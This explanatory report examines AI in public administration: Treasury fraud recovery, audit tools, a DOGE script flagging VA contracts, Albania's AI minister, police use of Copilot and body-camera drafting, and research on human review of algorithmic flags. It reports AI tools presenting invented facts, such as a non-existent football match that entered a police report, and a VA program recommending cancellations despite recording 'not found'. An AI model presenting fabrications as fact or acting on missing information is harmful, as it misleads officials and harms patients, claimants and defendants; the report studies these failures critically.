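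The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI Recovers $375M* reports a figure of over $375 million for the 2023 fiscal year. The department put the figure for 2024 at $1 billion. Miskell later told Congress that the Treasury had "prevented and recovered" over $1.9 billion in check fraud across 2024 and 2025 combined, which implies roughly $0.9 billion for 2025. Growth therefore seems to have stopped after 2024, even though the combined total includes prevented fraud as well as recovered money.

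All these figures come from the Treasury, which declined to give specific examples, according to The Hill's *Treasury Department uses AI to recover $1 billion in fraud*. They are hard to reconcile. The department told Nextgov/FCW (2024) that its overall total for 2023 was $652.7 million, including $346.2 million in recovered improper payments. But it had already credited the AI check process alone with $375 million, which is more than that $346.2 million. The figures may use different definitions, but then the Treasury needs to explain its year-on-year comparisons more fully.

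A bigger gap is the lack of a comparison with the old method. Check fraud was rising steeply, and banks filed over 680,000 suspicious activity reports about it in 2022, nearly double the year before. Recoveries could have grown even if the Treasury had been no better at detecting fraud. It would also help to know how many genuine checks the software flagged and how long the payees had to wait for their money.

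The 2024 announcement also gave a headline figure of more than $4 billion in fraud and improper payments, which news reports often associated with AI, but only about a quarter of it came from machine learning on checks. According to GAO's testimony, the Small Business Administration screened pandemic loans with fixed rules and no AI, and identified $4.7 billion in loans that went to ineligible recipients or paid for unauthorised expenses. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because identifying bad loans is easier than recovering the money, but fixed rules could clearly still find a large amount of improper lending.

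Federal agencies estimated $186 billion in improper payments for 2025, up $24 billion, according to GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026). The check-fraud figure for that year equals about 0.5% of that total. Most improper payments are overpayments, often to real people with real accounts. A model that looks for stolen or altered checks would not catch them.

### What the largest UK audit firms measure

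Company auditors have similar tools. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), reviewed how the six largest firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve and monitor automated tools. Some use machine learning to search all of a client's journals (the entries that record transactions or move sums between accounts) for unusual patterns.

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that none of the six firms formally monitored how these tools affected audit quality. The firms did track how many audit teams used the more popular tools, typically because they needed the figure for software licences. One firm reported usage against targets. Usage figures rise whether or not a tool finds anything, and a target gives teams a reason to run a tool even where it doesn't suit the client.

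All six firms tested their tools before release to check that they worked as intended, for instance by comparing a tool's output with the expected result. But the processes varied in maturity, only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on the approval form, and some older tools had never gone through formal approval. The firms acknowledged that their existing checks might not cover the extra risks of AI. The FRC urged them to fix this as soon as possible because audit teams were already using AI tools.

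These findings don't show that the tools fail, because a tool can work as designed and still add nothing to an audit, or catch errors that nobody attributes to it. Firms could test whether a tool helps by running it on past audits in which they later discovered a misstatement, or by giving it to some teams and not others and comparing what inspectors think of their work. The largest firms do enough audits to run either experiment.

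The evidence dates mainly from 2024, when the firms answered the FRC's questions, and practice may have improved since. The firms then used generative AI only for assistance, such as chatbots, and not to gather audit evidence. The FRC has since issued two sets of guidance. Its *AI in audit* (2025) sets out what auditors must record when a tool uses AI. The second, from March 2026, covers generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls this second set the first of its kind from any audit regulator.

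### Marking Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation

In February 2025 President Trump gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no government or health care experience, joined the VA review on 17 March for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. By the next day he had written a program that used language models to find contracts he thought the VA could do without and label them "MUNCHABLE". ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and its list of more than 2,000 flagged contracts.

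Some of the mistakes were simple reading errors. The program took each contract's value from its text, although public databases already held the correct figures. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. It also gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. He acknowledged that the code had flaws and said VA staff later corrected the values.

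The written test was a deeper problem. Lavingia told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but did not define the essential terms or explain how the VA works, according to ProPublica's separate analysis of the prompts. The model flagged internet service as "multiple layers removed" from patient care. It also flagged the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model had entered "not found" in every field for that contract, but still treated it as administrative and recommended cancelling it.

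A newer model could read whole contracts and would probably get more of the values right, but it still couldn't apply a definition that nobody had written. When information was missing, the program would still recommend cancelling the contract instead of referring it to a person. ProPublica found that the only clarifications Lavingia and his colleagues added in response to earlier errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, not contracts it had flagged wrongly.

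The extent of the harm is less certain. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. The VA might have cancelled some of them without the program. Lavingia said no contract ended without human review. The department called the exercise a "commonsense precedent" and said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed decisions several times. But staff told ProPublica that during an earlier round of DOGE cuts they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited their justifications to 255 characters.

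ProPublica later reported that the VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts in total, while Democrats on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee counted 655 and found significant errors in the department's lists. Two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate, ProPublica also reported. Without an accurate list of cancelled contracts, outsiders can't work out how often the reviewers overruled the program.

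### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI avatar called Diella as minister for public procurement. Diella had previously been a virtual assistant on the website where Albanians apply for official documents. Rama said Diella would award all public tenders and make them "100%" free of corruption, but the government gave no details of human oversight, according to the Greek news site Reporter. The opposition called the appointment ridiculous and unconstitutional, according to the McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, which adds that Diella would not handle procurement alone.

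Rama argued that software has no personal interests, and nobody can bribe a language model with money. But a corrupt official can write a tender that only one company can win, and a model that scores the bids faultlessly will then choose that company. People also decide what the model reads and which criteria it applies. The Albanian news site 24 Orë relayed a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project that the state agency behind Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders.

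The plan has since changed. By mid-November 2026 Rama had announced a second system, Gjoni, which would join Diella and focus on a range of procurement processes. Rama says in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* that, contrary to early statements about the idea, the process won't be "closed off on Diella's screen" and anyone with concerns will be able to check it manually. Manual checks would help losing bidders, provided that the records show why each bid won or lost.

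AI still seems to play little part in awarding Albanian contracts. The Media and Information Agency's undated notice *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj aims to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year. Neither her announcement nor Rama's names a tender that Diella has awarded.

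## Language models in police investigations

Detectives can use language models to read case files, much as auditors can use them to read contracts. The particular risk in policing is that text the model writes may end up in a court statement or in advice that another public body acts on. West Midlands Police used Microsoft Copilot, a general office assistant, to research a football match, and a Derbyshire detective is under investigation over alleged misuse of the same tool.

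### Searching, summarising and drafting

A seized phone may hold 40,000 messages, and a keyword search for "cocaine" will miss one that reads "bring the stuff". A language model can instead convert each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a detective types a question, the software converts it the same way and shows the messages with the closest lists. Some relevant messages will still rank too low for anyone to read, but each result is an original message that the detective can check.

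A summary replaces the original with new text. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, based on its instructions, any documents it has and what it has written so far. Likely text is often true, but this process doesn't guarantee it. A hallucination is something false that a model presents as fact.

Suppose a witness says, "A man in a red jacket took the bag. It looked like Daniel, but I didn't have my glasses on." One summary might read, "The witness saw a man who looked like Daniel take the bag." This is accurate but omits that the witness wasn't wearing their glasses, which could determine whether the evidence is worth anything. Another might read, "The witness, who knows Daniel well, saw him take the bag." The witness never said how well they knew Daniel. A detective can catch the invented detail by looking for its source, but can only catch the omission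 by reading the whole statement, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

Small error rates add up in long documents. If each claim in a summary has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a summary with 20 claims has an 82% chance of being free of errors (0.99²⁰). With 100 claims, the chance falls to 37%. The errors will usually read as smoothly as the rest of the summary.

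Police can also use language models for redaction, the removal of private details before a file is shared. If a model removes an informant's name but leaves "the only dentist in the village", readers can still identify the informant. If it removes too much, it may hide a fact that would help the defence.

Detectives keep decision logs, which record what they decided and why, so that others can later judge whether each choice was reasonable given what they knew. The log may still be sound if a language model only tidies up an officer's notes. But a model can produce a plausible reason for almost any decision, so if it supplies the reasons, the log no longer shows why the officer acted.

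### The match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. West Midlands Police advised the city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the council on safety at sports grounds. A "gold" commander set the police strategy and a "silver" commander wrote the tactical plan.

Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told MPs in a letter that the force's intelligence manager had used Copilot on 5 September to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK (Guildford, 2026). The results included a match against West Ham United that never happened. The silver commander received the results by email the same day and noted them in his plan, and the intelligence manager presented them to the first gold meeting on 17 September.

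That same day, an assistant chief constable told an ethics panel that the force had written a policy on Copilot and was still working out what training staff needed, according to minutes quoted by The JC, a Jewish newspaper. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, later cited evidence that the Copilot search was unauthorised.

The police were more worried about what had happened in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax. Officers discussed that match with Dutch police on 1 October and briefed the advisory group on 7 October. Two days later the group's chair asked for a clearer reason to exclude away fans. The gold commander replied in a letter on 10 October, describing disorder "targeted towards Muslim communities" and people "thrown into the river". The committee found that some of the questionable information in this letter came from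 an AI search.

On 16 October the group advised that no Maccabi fans should attend. The government objected, and the group met again on 24 October to reconsider. In a report for that meeting, the silver commander gave the date of the West Ham match as 9 November 2023 and the competition as the Europa Conference League.

Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found seven other inaccuracies in the report. The report claimed that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers, according to *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). Dutch commanders told his inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 only in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. The report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into the river. The Dutch police said that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had gone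 into a canal, and that members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown him in.

Copilot was not the source of every error. Guildford later described the figure of 5,000 as a "professional assumption".

### From denial to admission

Guildford told the Home Affairs Committee on 1 December that the West Ham error came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026, he told the MPs, "We do not use AI", and said an officer had "basically Googled" earlier matches, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* (2026).

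He wrote to the committee on 12 January to admit that the match had come from Copilot. He said he had learned this only on 9 January and had believed his earlier answers were true. The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it. But it understood that people within the force had disclosed the use of AI by 6 January, and it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". The criticism seems fair, because the search results had been in an email since September and MPs had given him five weeks' notice that they wanted to know where the match came from.

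Cooke published his preliminary findings on 14 January, and the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had lost confidence in Guildford. Storey reports in *Police chief referred to watchdog days after retiring over Maccabi ban scandal* that Guildford retired that Friday. The acting chief constable, Scott Green, suspended the use of Copilot "until further notice" and promised training, according to The JC.

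The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), announced in August 2026 that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, along with that of three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, and says Guildford may have failed to ensure that the 24 October report received enough scrutiny. The IOPC had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer, and stressed that its notices don't necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

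### How much of the ban rested on the error

The invented match had little direct influence on the original ban. The advisory group decided on the ban after oral briefings on 7 and 16 October, which Cooke found broadly accurate. The match first appeared in the group's papers a week later, and the sentence Cooke quotes doesn't mention any trouble at it. The IOPC's statement that the 24 October briefing "underpinned" the ban can be true only of the decision to keep it.

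Other material from Copilot may have mattered more. According to the Home Affairs Committee, the "tipping point" for the police was their assessment of the disorder in Amsterdam. The committee learned from confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. At least some AI-sourced claims reached the advisory group's chair in the letter of 10 October, six days before the decision. Cooke says the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they chose their recommendation, even though the second oral briefing didn't repeat them.

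There was also a real risk unrelated to AI. In early September the police received high-confidence intelligence about local tension, including a call among some people in Birmingham to "arm themselves". The force might well have recommended a ban even without Copilot. But the chair had promised that the 24 October meeting would be "a wholly fresh consideration", and by then the main document before the group contained false claims, some of them from AI.

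Cooke's central finding was confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. The errors he listed fit this finding well, since all except the West Ham match made the disorder look worse or the Maccabi fans look more threatening. Carelessness alone would probably have produced some errors in the other direction. He found no evidence that antisemitism played a part in the recommendation.

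Copilot therefore contributed to the failure but was not its main cause. A tool that quickly supplies plausible claims is especially risky for a team that has already made up its mind, because nobody feels a need to check claims that fit the team's view. Taking the tool away would not have corrected the figure of 5,000 officers. Cooke found that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure. But the invented match came from the intelligence manager, so sending all the material through that structure might not have caught the error unless someone had also checked a fixture list.

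### Two inquiries in Derbyshire

Two separate inquiries into the use of AI at Derbyshire Police became public in 2026. Both concern allegations, and neither has produced a published finding of wrongdoing.

The first is a criminal investigation into whether an officer perverted the course of justice by using AI to "create evidential material in a number of cases". The force has not said what the material was or which cases it involved, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence*. When the inquiry became public in June, police had made no arrests and had taken the officer off frontline duties. The Crown Prosecution Service was contacting defence teams and courts whose cases might be affected, according to Henrys, in *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’*. Lawyers will have to review those cases even if the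 officer is cleared.

The second is an IOPC misconduct investigation into a detective's use of Copilot. Derbyshire Police referred the case on 23 June, and the IOPC opened its investigation in August, according to LBC's *Police watchdog investigating detective over ‘inappropriate’ use of AI* (2026). The detective allegedly used AI to create policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions, and allegedly entered sensitive operational and personal data. In its statement, the IOPC (2026) does not accuse the detective of inventing evidence.

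If the allegation is true, the main problem is the same as with decision logs. A risk assessment is supposed to record an officer's judgement about a danger, for instance to a witness. If Copilot wrote it, the file would look complete even if nobody had made that judgement.

Derbyshire had authorised Copilot in May 2025 for drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that officers entered no operational, sensitive or personal data. That condition seems to leave few police reports that officers could draft with it, since most name people or describe operations. In October the IOPC warned that officers were at risk of "accidental" AI misconduct and urged chief constables to review their policies. Rules like Derbyshire's make such accidents likely, because the permitted tasks often require the forbidden data.

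### Reports drafted from body-camera audio

Some software is built specifically for police paperwork. Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon, drafts reports from the cameras' audio. In such systems, software transcribes the speech, a language model rewrites the transcript as a narrative, and the officer corrects and signs it.

Each step can introduce errors. The transcript may turn "I didn't know him" into "I did know him", or give one speaker's words to another. If an officer asks "Did he push you?" and the woman nods, the audio contains no answer, so the model may leave out the push or guess. The model also can't include what the officer saw or smelled unless someone mentioned it aloud. *UK police officer uses AI to create evidence in multiple criminal cases* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Utah police report that claimed an officer had turned into a frog. A missing "not" is harder to notice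 than an error like this and could easily remain in a report until trial.

The time a language model saves on a police report depends on how carefully the officer checks its draft. Suppose a report takes 30 minutes to write by hand and a draft takes 5 minutes to read. An officer who only reads the draft saves 25 minutes, but one who also replays a 20-minute recording to check it saves 5. A force that measures only how fast officers finish would therefore overlook the risk that some save time by skipping checks. A fair test would assign the tool to some reports at random and measure both the time spent and the errors that supervisors and lawyers find later.

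If the software doesn't keep the first draft, nobody can tell whether a false sentence in the signed report came from the model or the officer, and an officer under questioning can attribute it to either. The force also can't see how often officers correct the drafts. A notice that AI helped write a report is useful because it alerts the defence to ask about it, but it doesn't show which sentences to ask about.

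### What a court needs to see

A court that has to decide whether to rely on AI-assisted material needs five things. The invented West Ham match shows what each would contribute:

| Record | What it reveals | For the West Ham match |
|---|---|---|
| The source | Whether anything supports the claim | A fixture list shows no such match |
| The prompt | What the user asked and took for granted | Whether the question assumed that there had been a recent match |
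| The first draft | What the model itself wrote | Whether Copilot gave the match as a fact or with a warning |
| The edits | What people later added or removed | Whether anyone dropped such a warning before 24 October |
| A name | Who checked the claim and can answer for it | Whom MPs should have questioned in December |

The source matters most, because it can settle whether the claim is true. The other records help to explain how a false claim got into the file and whether others may have got in the same way. A court can't recover the first draft by rerunning the prompt, because the model may answer differently and its maker may have updated it since. Because a lawyer can't cross-examine Copilot, the records have to name someone who checked the claim and can be questioned about it.

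Police could object that nobody has to keep every handwritten draft, and that more records mean more work for prosecutors and defence lawyers. These are good reasons to limit the rule to material that ends up in evidence or supports an official decision. But discarding handwritten notes can also cause problems. The West Midlands officer who spoke to Dutch police on 1 October turned his notes into an email and threw the originals away. Nobody had recorded the meeting and accounts of it differed, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said.

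### The police case and PoliceAI

The strongest reason for using these tools is the volume of material. At five seconds per message, a detective would need more than 55 hours to read 40,000 messages from a phone. Without software, the detective would probably read only a small part of them, and could miss messages that clear a suspect as easily as incriminating ones. A search tool that overlooks some messages may still be better than such a partial reading.

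*‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (Jacques, 2026) quotes James Arrowsmith, a lawyer who advises local authorities on AI. He argues that the West Midlands "mishap" should not stop public bodies from adopting new technology. He also points out that AI now reaches workplaces through search engines and browser plug-ins, often without the organisation's knowledge. A force that bans Copilot may therefore still be using AI, and a chief constable would need to check before saying "We do not use AI".

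PoliceAI, the national centre launched in June 2026, helps police forces use AI rather than running a single system of its own. Its interim director, Alex Murray, said at the launch that police must "keep pace" with crime and technology by adopting AI responsibly. But the centre has told some forces to stop using generative AI to prepare court statements because it can hallucinate. Wilkins quotes Murray as explaining to the Financial Times that "we need to slow it down a bit."

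The centre's caution about court statements is sensible. An officer can check an AI video search against the footage, and a human translator can check important passages of an AI translation. A court statement is supposed to be the witness's own account, but if a model writes it, there may be no earlier version to compare it with.

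## Human review of what the system flags

In most of the systems described so far, a person reviews a flag before a decision is made. In Amsterdam an employee would have checked each of Smart Check's flags, and in London officers compare the two faces before they stop anyone. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model for allocating humanitarian aid, states the usual rule that software may put a case in a queue for a person but "may not reject anyone on its own". How much this rule protects people depends on what the reviewer can do with the queue.

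### What a reviewer can add

Suppose software flags a woman's benefit claim because a man receives bank statements at her address. A caseworker who knows that she takes in lodgers can ask for the tenancy agreement and then close the case. The caseworker adds context and evidence that the model lacked, and has the authority to dismiss the flag. A reviewer who only rereads the same bank record has little to add, and one who needs a manager's permission to drop a flag may keep it despite having doubts.

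Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so appointing a reviewer is not enough. The reviewer must be able to recognise a problem and have the power to act on it. In practice, this requires time, access to the underlying records and experience with similar cases.

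Reviewers must also be able to disagree with the system without being penalized. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* points out that only lenient mistakes become visible in bail decisions. A released defendant may miss the trial, but nobody learns whether a detained one would have turned up. The imbalance is smaller in benefit cases, where people can appeal, but a reviewer who dismisses a flag on a real fraud is still on record as having done so.

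Human review works like a second test after the score. The odds that a flag is correct after review equal the odds before review, multiplied by the share of correct flags the reviewer keeps and divided by the share of false flags the reviewer keeps. A reviewer who keeps 80% of both leaves the precision unchanged. The agency has fewer cases to pursue, but each is as likely as before to involve an innocent person.

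### The hours a real check takes

The million-claims example produced 63,000 flags, of which 49,000 were false. Checking each flag for ten minutes takes 10,500 hours, or between six and seven full-time reviewers at 1,600 hours a year. An hour per flag takes 63,000 hours and about 39 reviewers. The hours below follow from the example, but the shares of flags that reviewers keep are invented:

| | No review | Ten minutes per flag | One hour per flag |
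|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 0 | 10,500 | 63,000 |
| Correct flags kept | 14,000 | 12,600 (90%) | 12,600 (90%) |
| False flags kept | 49,000 | 39,200 (80%) | 9,800 (20%) |
| Precision | 22% | 24% | 56% |

If reviewers spent ten minutes on each flag, the agency could truthfully say that a person had checked every case, but it would still wrongly pursue 39,200 people, and precision would rise by only two points. The longer check takes 52,500 more hours and spares another 29,400 people, which is less than two hours of staff time for each person spared. That seems a small amount of time compared with the harm of a wrongful investigation, but an agency that bought the software to save staff time may not be willing to hire 39 reviewers.

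The agency could instead raise the threshold. The high threshold in the earlier example produced 17,800 flags, which would take 17,800 hours to check at an hour each, but the agency would miss another 6,000 wrongful claims because reviewers would never see them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) similarly argues that oversight of public services in general depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent the reviewers are.

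### Experiments on following the machine

Automation bias can lead people to overlook a problem because no alert appeared, or to follow an alert that is wrong. The second error harms people who are wrongly flagged. Time pressure and complex tasks can make the bias worse, according to research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested how people use risk scores in decisions about releasing defendants before trial. They built a model from the records of defendants whom US courts had released, so they knew who had later been rearrested or missed a court date. They then recruited 554 people online and asked each to estimate the risk of either outcome for 25 defendants, in steps of 10%. About half, chosen at random, saw the model's score as well as each defendant's profile. Participants earned more money for more accurate estimates.

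| | People without the score | People with the score | The score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, with a 50% cut-off | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |
| Average accuracy, where 1 is perfect | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |

Seeing the score made people more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the score alone. Only 24% of the participants who saw it were more accurate than the score over their 25 cases. The more confident participants were in their predictions, the less accurate they tended to be, and their opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw.

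Green and Chen also measured how far the score moved people:

influence = (estimate with the score − estimate without it) / (score − estimate without it)

If people estimate a 30% risk without seeing the score, a score of 50% is 20 points higher. If people who see the score estimate 42%, their estimate is 12 points higher, so the score's influence is 12 / 20 = 0.6. The average influence in the experiment was 0.61, so participants gave the score somewhat more weight than their own judgement.

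These participants were not judges, and they saw only the five facts the model used, plus the defendant's race and gender. They could not telephone an employer or ask why a defendant had missed an earlier hearing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people rarely improve a prediction by reconsidering the same facts, but weak evidence about reviewers who collect new ones. The visual check before Alvi Choudhury's arrest was closer to reconsidering the same facts.

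Some evidence comes from officials at work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, one of the two researchers, describes a study of London police by Fussey and Murray. The officers judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they really were, which implies that at most a third of the matches were right. The Met's current system makes far fewer mistakes, so officers have better reason to trust it, but the rare false alert may be harder to catch. A review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

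*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites that review and reports a newer experiment with future officials. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, tried to identify targets in a military scenario. They then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in an earlier survey. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched the quality of its advice more closely than the public's did.

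The researchers suggest that military training, which at West Point includes AI, helped the cadets, but they concede they can't prove it. West Point also selects its students, and fewer than half of the invited students completed the survey. A 12-minute survey also doesn't reproduce the fatigue of a reviewer on the fortieth file of the day. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or relies on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks, and both experiments here fit that description.

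### When reviewers reject good advice

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues point out that it can do as much harm as automation bias. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output and shot the aircraft down. An agency that worries only about rubber-stamping can miss this kind of error.

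From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consult a risk tool in every pretrial release decision. The tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90% of defendants. According to a study that Green and Chen cite, the share judges released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, then drifted back towards its old level. Judges weigh more than risk, so not every departure from the tool was a mistake. But research from several parts of the US suggests that judges depart from such tools mainly to detain people, and that they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

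Participants in the 2019 experiment also used advice selectively. When the score was higher than their unaided estimates, it moved their estimates about 26% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants also went above the score in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. This was partly because they reacted to prior arrests and convictions, which the model had already counted. A score that treats two groups alike can therefore still lead to unequal decisions.

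Showing people a score can also change what they care about. In a later experiment on simulated government decisions, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) found that risk scores made participants more averse to risk and reduced government aid by 8.3%. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) warns that fraud examiners may favour fraud patterns they already know, so they might keep a flag that resembles last year's scheme and drop one that points to a new scheme.

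The most encouraging field evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-protection staff use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined what staff did when the tool displayed wrong scores, and Green reports that they overrode many of the errors. So experienced staff can sometimes correct a tool's errors, which the online participants couldn't do.

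### Losing the skill to disagree

Experienced staff may lose their skills over time. *The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 opinion article from the World Economic Forum, argues that reviewers stay competent through practice, which software increasingly takes away. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. The article gives no measurements of such a decline among public officials, but older research on automation also found that people's skills deteriorate when machines take over part of their work.

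Fraud reviewers who see only flagged claims could gradually forget what an ordinary claim looks like, and may start to suspect oddities that thousands of honest people share. The article proposes that reviewers regularly practise without the system, much as pilots practise flying without autopilot. This would also help caseworkers screen applications themselves if their agency had to switch its software off, as Amsterdam did.

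### Green's objection and the person who takes the blame

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict only decisions that software makes alone, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having an official click "approve". Others call for human discretion or for "meaningful" oversight, but none of these defines "meaningful".

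Green says the evidence suggests that people can't reliably correct an algorithm's errors. He argues that a rule relying on them to do so therefore makes a faulty tool look safe enough to use and lets the agency avoid harder questions about whether it should use the tool at all. If officials often have to overrule a tool, he says, the agency should repair it or stop using it.

He illustrates this with *Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of rearrest, when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the tool's errors, and upheld Loomis's sentence because he would have received the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it can only confirm the sentence a judge would have passed anyway. To improve sentences, the score must change some of them, and in those cases the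 court could no longer offer the reassurance that the sentence would have been the same without it.

When such a system goes wrong, the human reviewer can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, an operator with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure and so protect the system and the organisation behind it. In the earlier example, managers chose the threshold and allowed ten minutes per flag, but the caseworker's name is on the decision to pursue an innocent claimant. Gaube and colleagues warn of the same arrangement, in which people have "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

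Green's objection is persuasive against using human review to justify a bad tool. It is less persuasive as a claim that review achieves nothing, given the results from Allegheny and how little information most experiments gave their participants. Green wants agencies to justify each tool in writing, show evidence that the proposed human review works, and obtain public approval before using the tool. He does not conclude that the software should decide alone.

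Agencies could produce some of that evidence themselves. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), researchers gave a judge a pretrial risk score in randomly selected cases only, to compare the judge's decisions with and without it. A benefits office could do the same with its caseworkers.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-tested remedy is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the score. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen compared six arrangements. In the study, 1,156 people predicted the behaviour of defendants and 732 predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Participants who made a prediction, then saw the score and predicted again were the most accurate in both settings. But they couldn't tell how accurate they or the model were, and racial bias in how people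 used the score persisted under every arrangement.

This remedy is harder to apply to a queue of flagged cases, because a reviewer who opens a file already knows the software found it suspicious. The agency could hide this by mixing in unflagged cases. But if only one file in ten were unflagged, reviewers would still reasonably assume any given file was flagged, so hiding the flags would mean reviewing many more unflagged files. Those extra files would at least show the agency some of what the software misses.

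Another proposal is to seed the queue with cases whose answers the agency already knows, and count how many the reviewer gets right. The agency should use closed or invented cases, so that a mistake harms nobody. Lyell and Coiera's finding that people who meet errors more often seem to stay more alert supports this idea indirectly, but seeding has not been proven to work in public agencies.

Seeded cases would help measure how often reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly keeps 40 of 50 seeded false flags, the estimated error rate is 80%, give or take 11 percentage points, which is accurate enough to reveal a serious problem. It is less clear whether telling reviewers their results would improve their performance. When Green and Chen told participants the real outcome after each prediction, the participants did no better than people who had never seen a score. But people learn little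 about a probability from a single outcome, because a defendant with a 20% risk still misses court or is rearrested one time in five. Reviewers might learn more from a seeded file that contains a definite error.

Many organisations examine only the cases in which a reviewer overruled the software, so agreeing is easier because nobody has to defend it. Auditing a random sample of agreements as well would remove that incentive. The evidence is again indirect. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and consider more information, which reduces automation bias. To get that benefit without turning reviewers into Elish's scapegoat, an agency would have to ask them for their reasons rather than punish them for errors they could not have found in ten minutes.

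Override rates are the easiest measure to collect. European data-protection guidance treats very frequent agreement with the software as a sign that it is in effect deciding alone, and *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses the documented frequency of rejections to judge whether oversight is nominal. But the right rate depends on the system's precision. A perfect reviewer would reject 78% of flags in the million-claims example but fewer than 1% of the Met's face-matching alerts.

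A low override rate can therefore show that a review is failing. If reviewers rejected only 5% of the 63,000 flags, at least 45,850 innocent people would remain under suspicion, even if every rejection were correct. A high rate doesn't prove that a review is working, because reviewers who rejected 78% of the flags at random would reach the ideal rate while dropping about 10,900 correct flags. Green adds that people's overrides often make decisions worse, so setting staff a target for overrides could do harm. Override rates become useful when the agency combines them with seeded cases or audits that show which rejections were right.

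Explaining how a model reached its output is a popular remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong advice more, and other research in which seeing how a model works made people less able to spot its errors.

### What Article 14 requires

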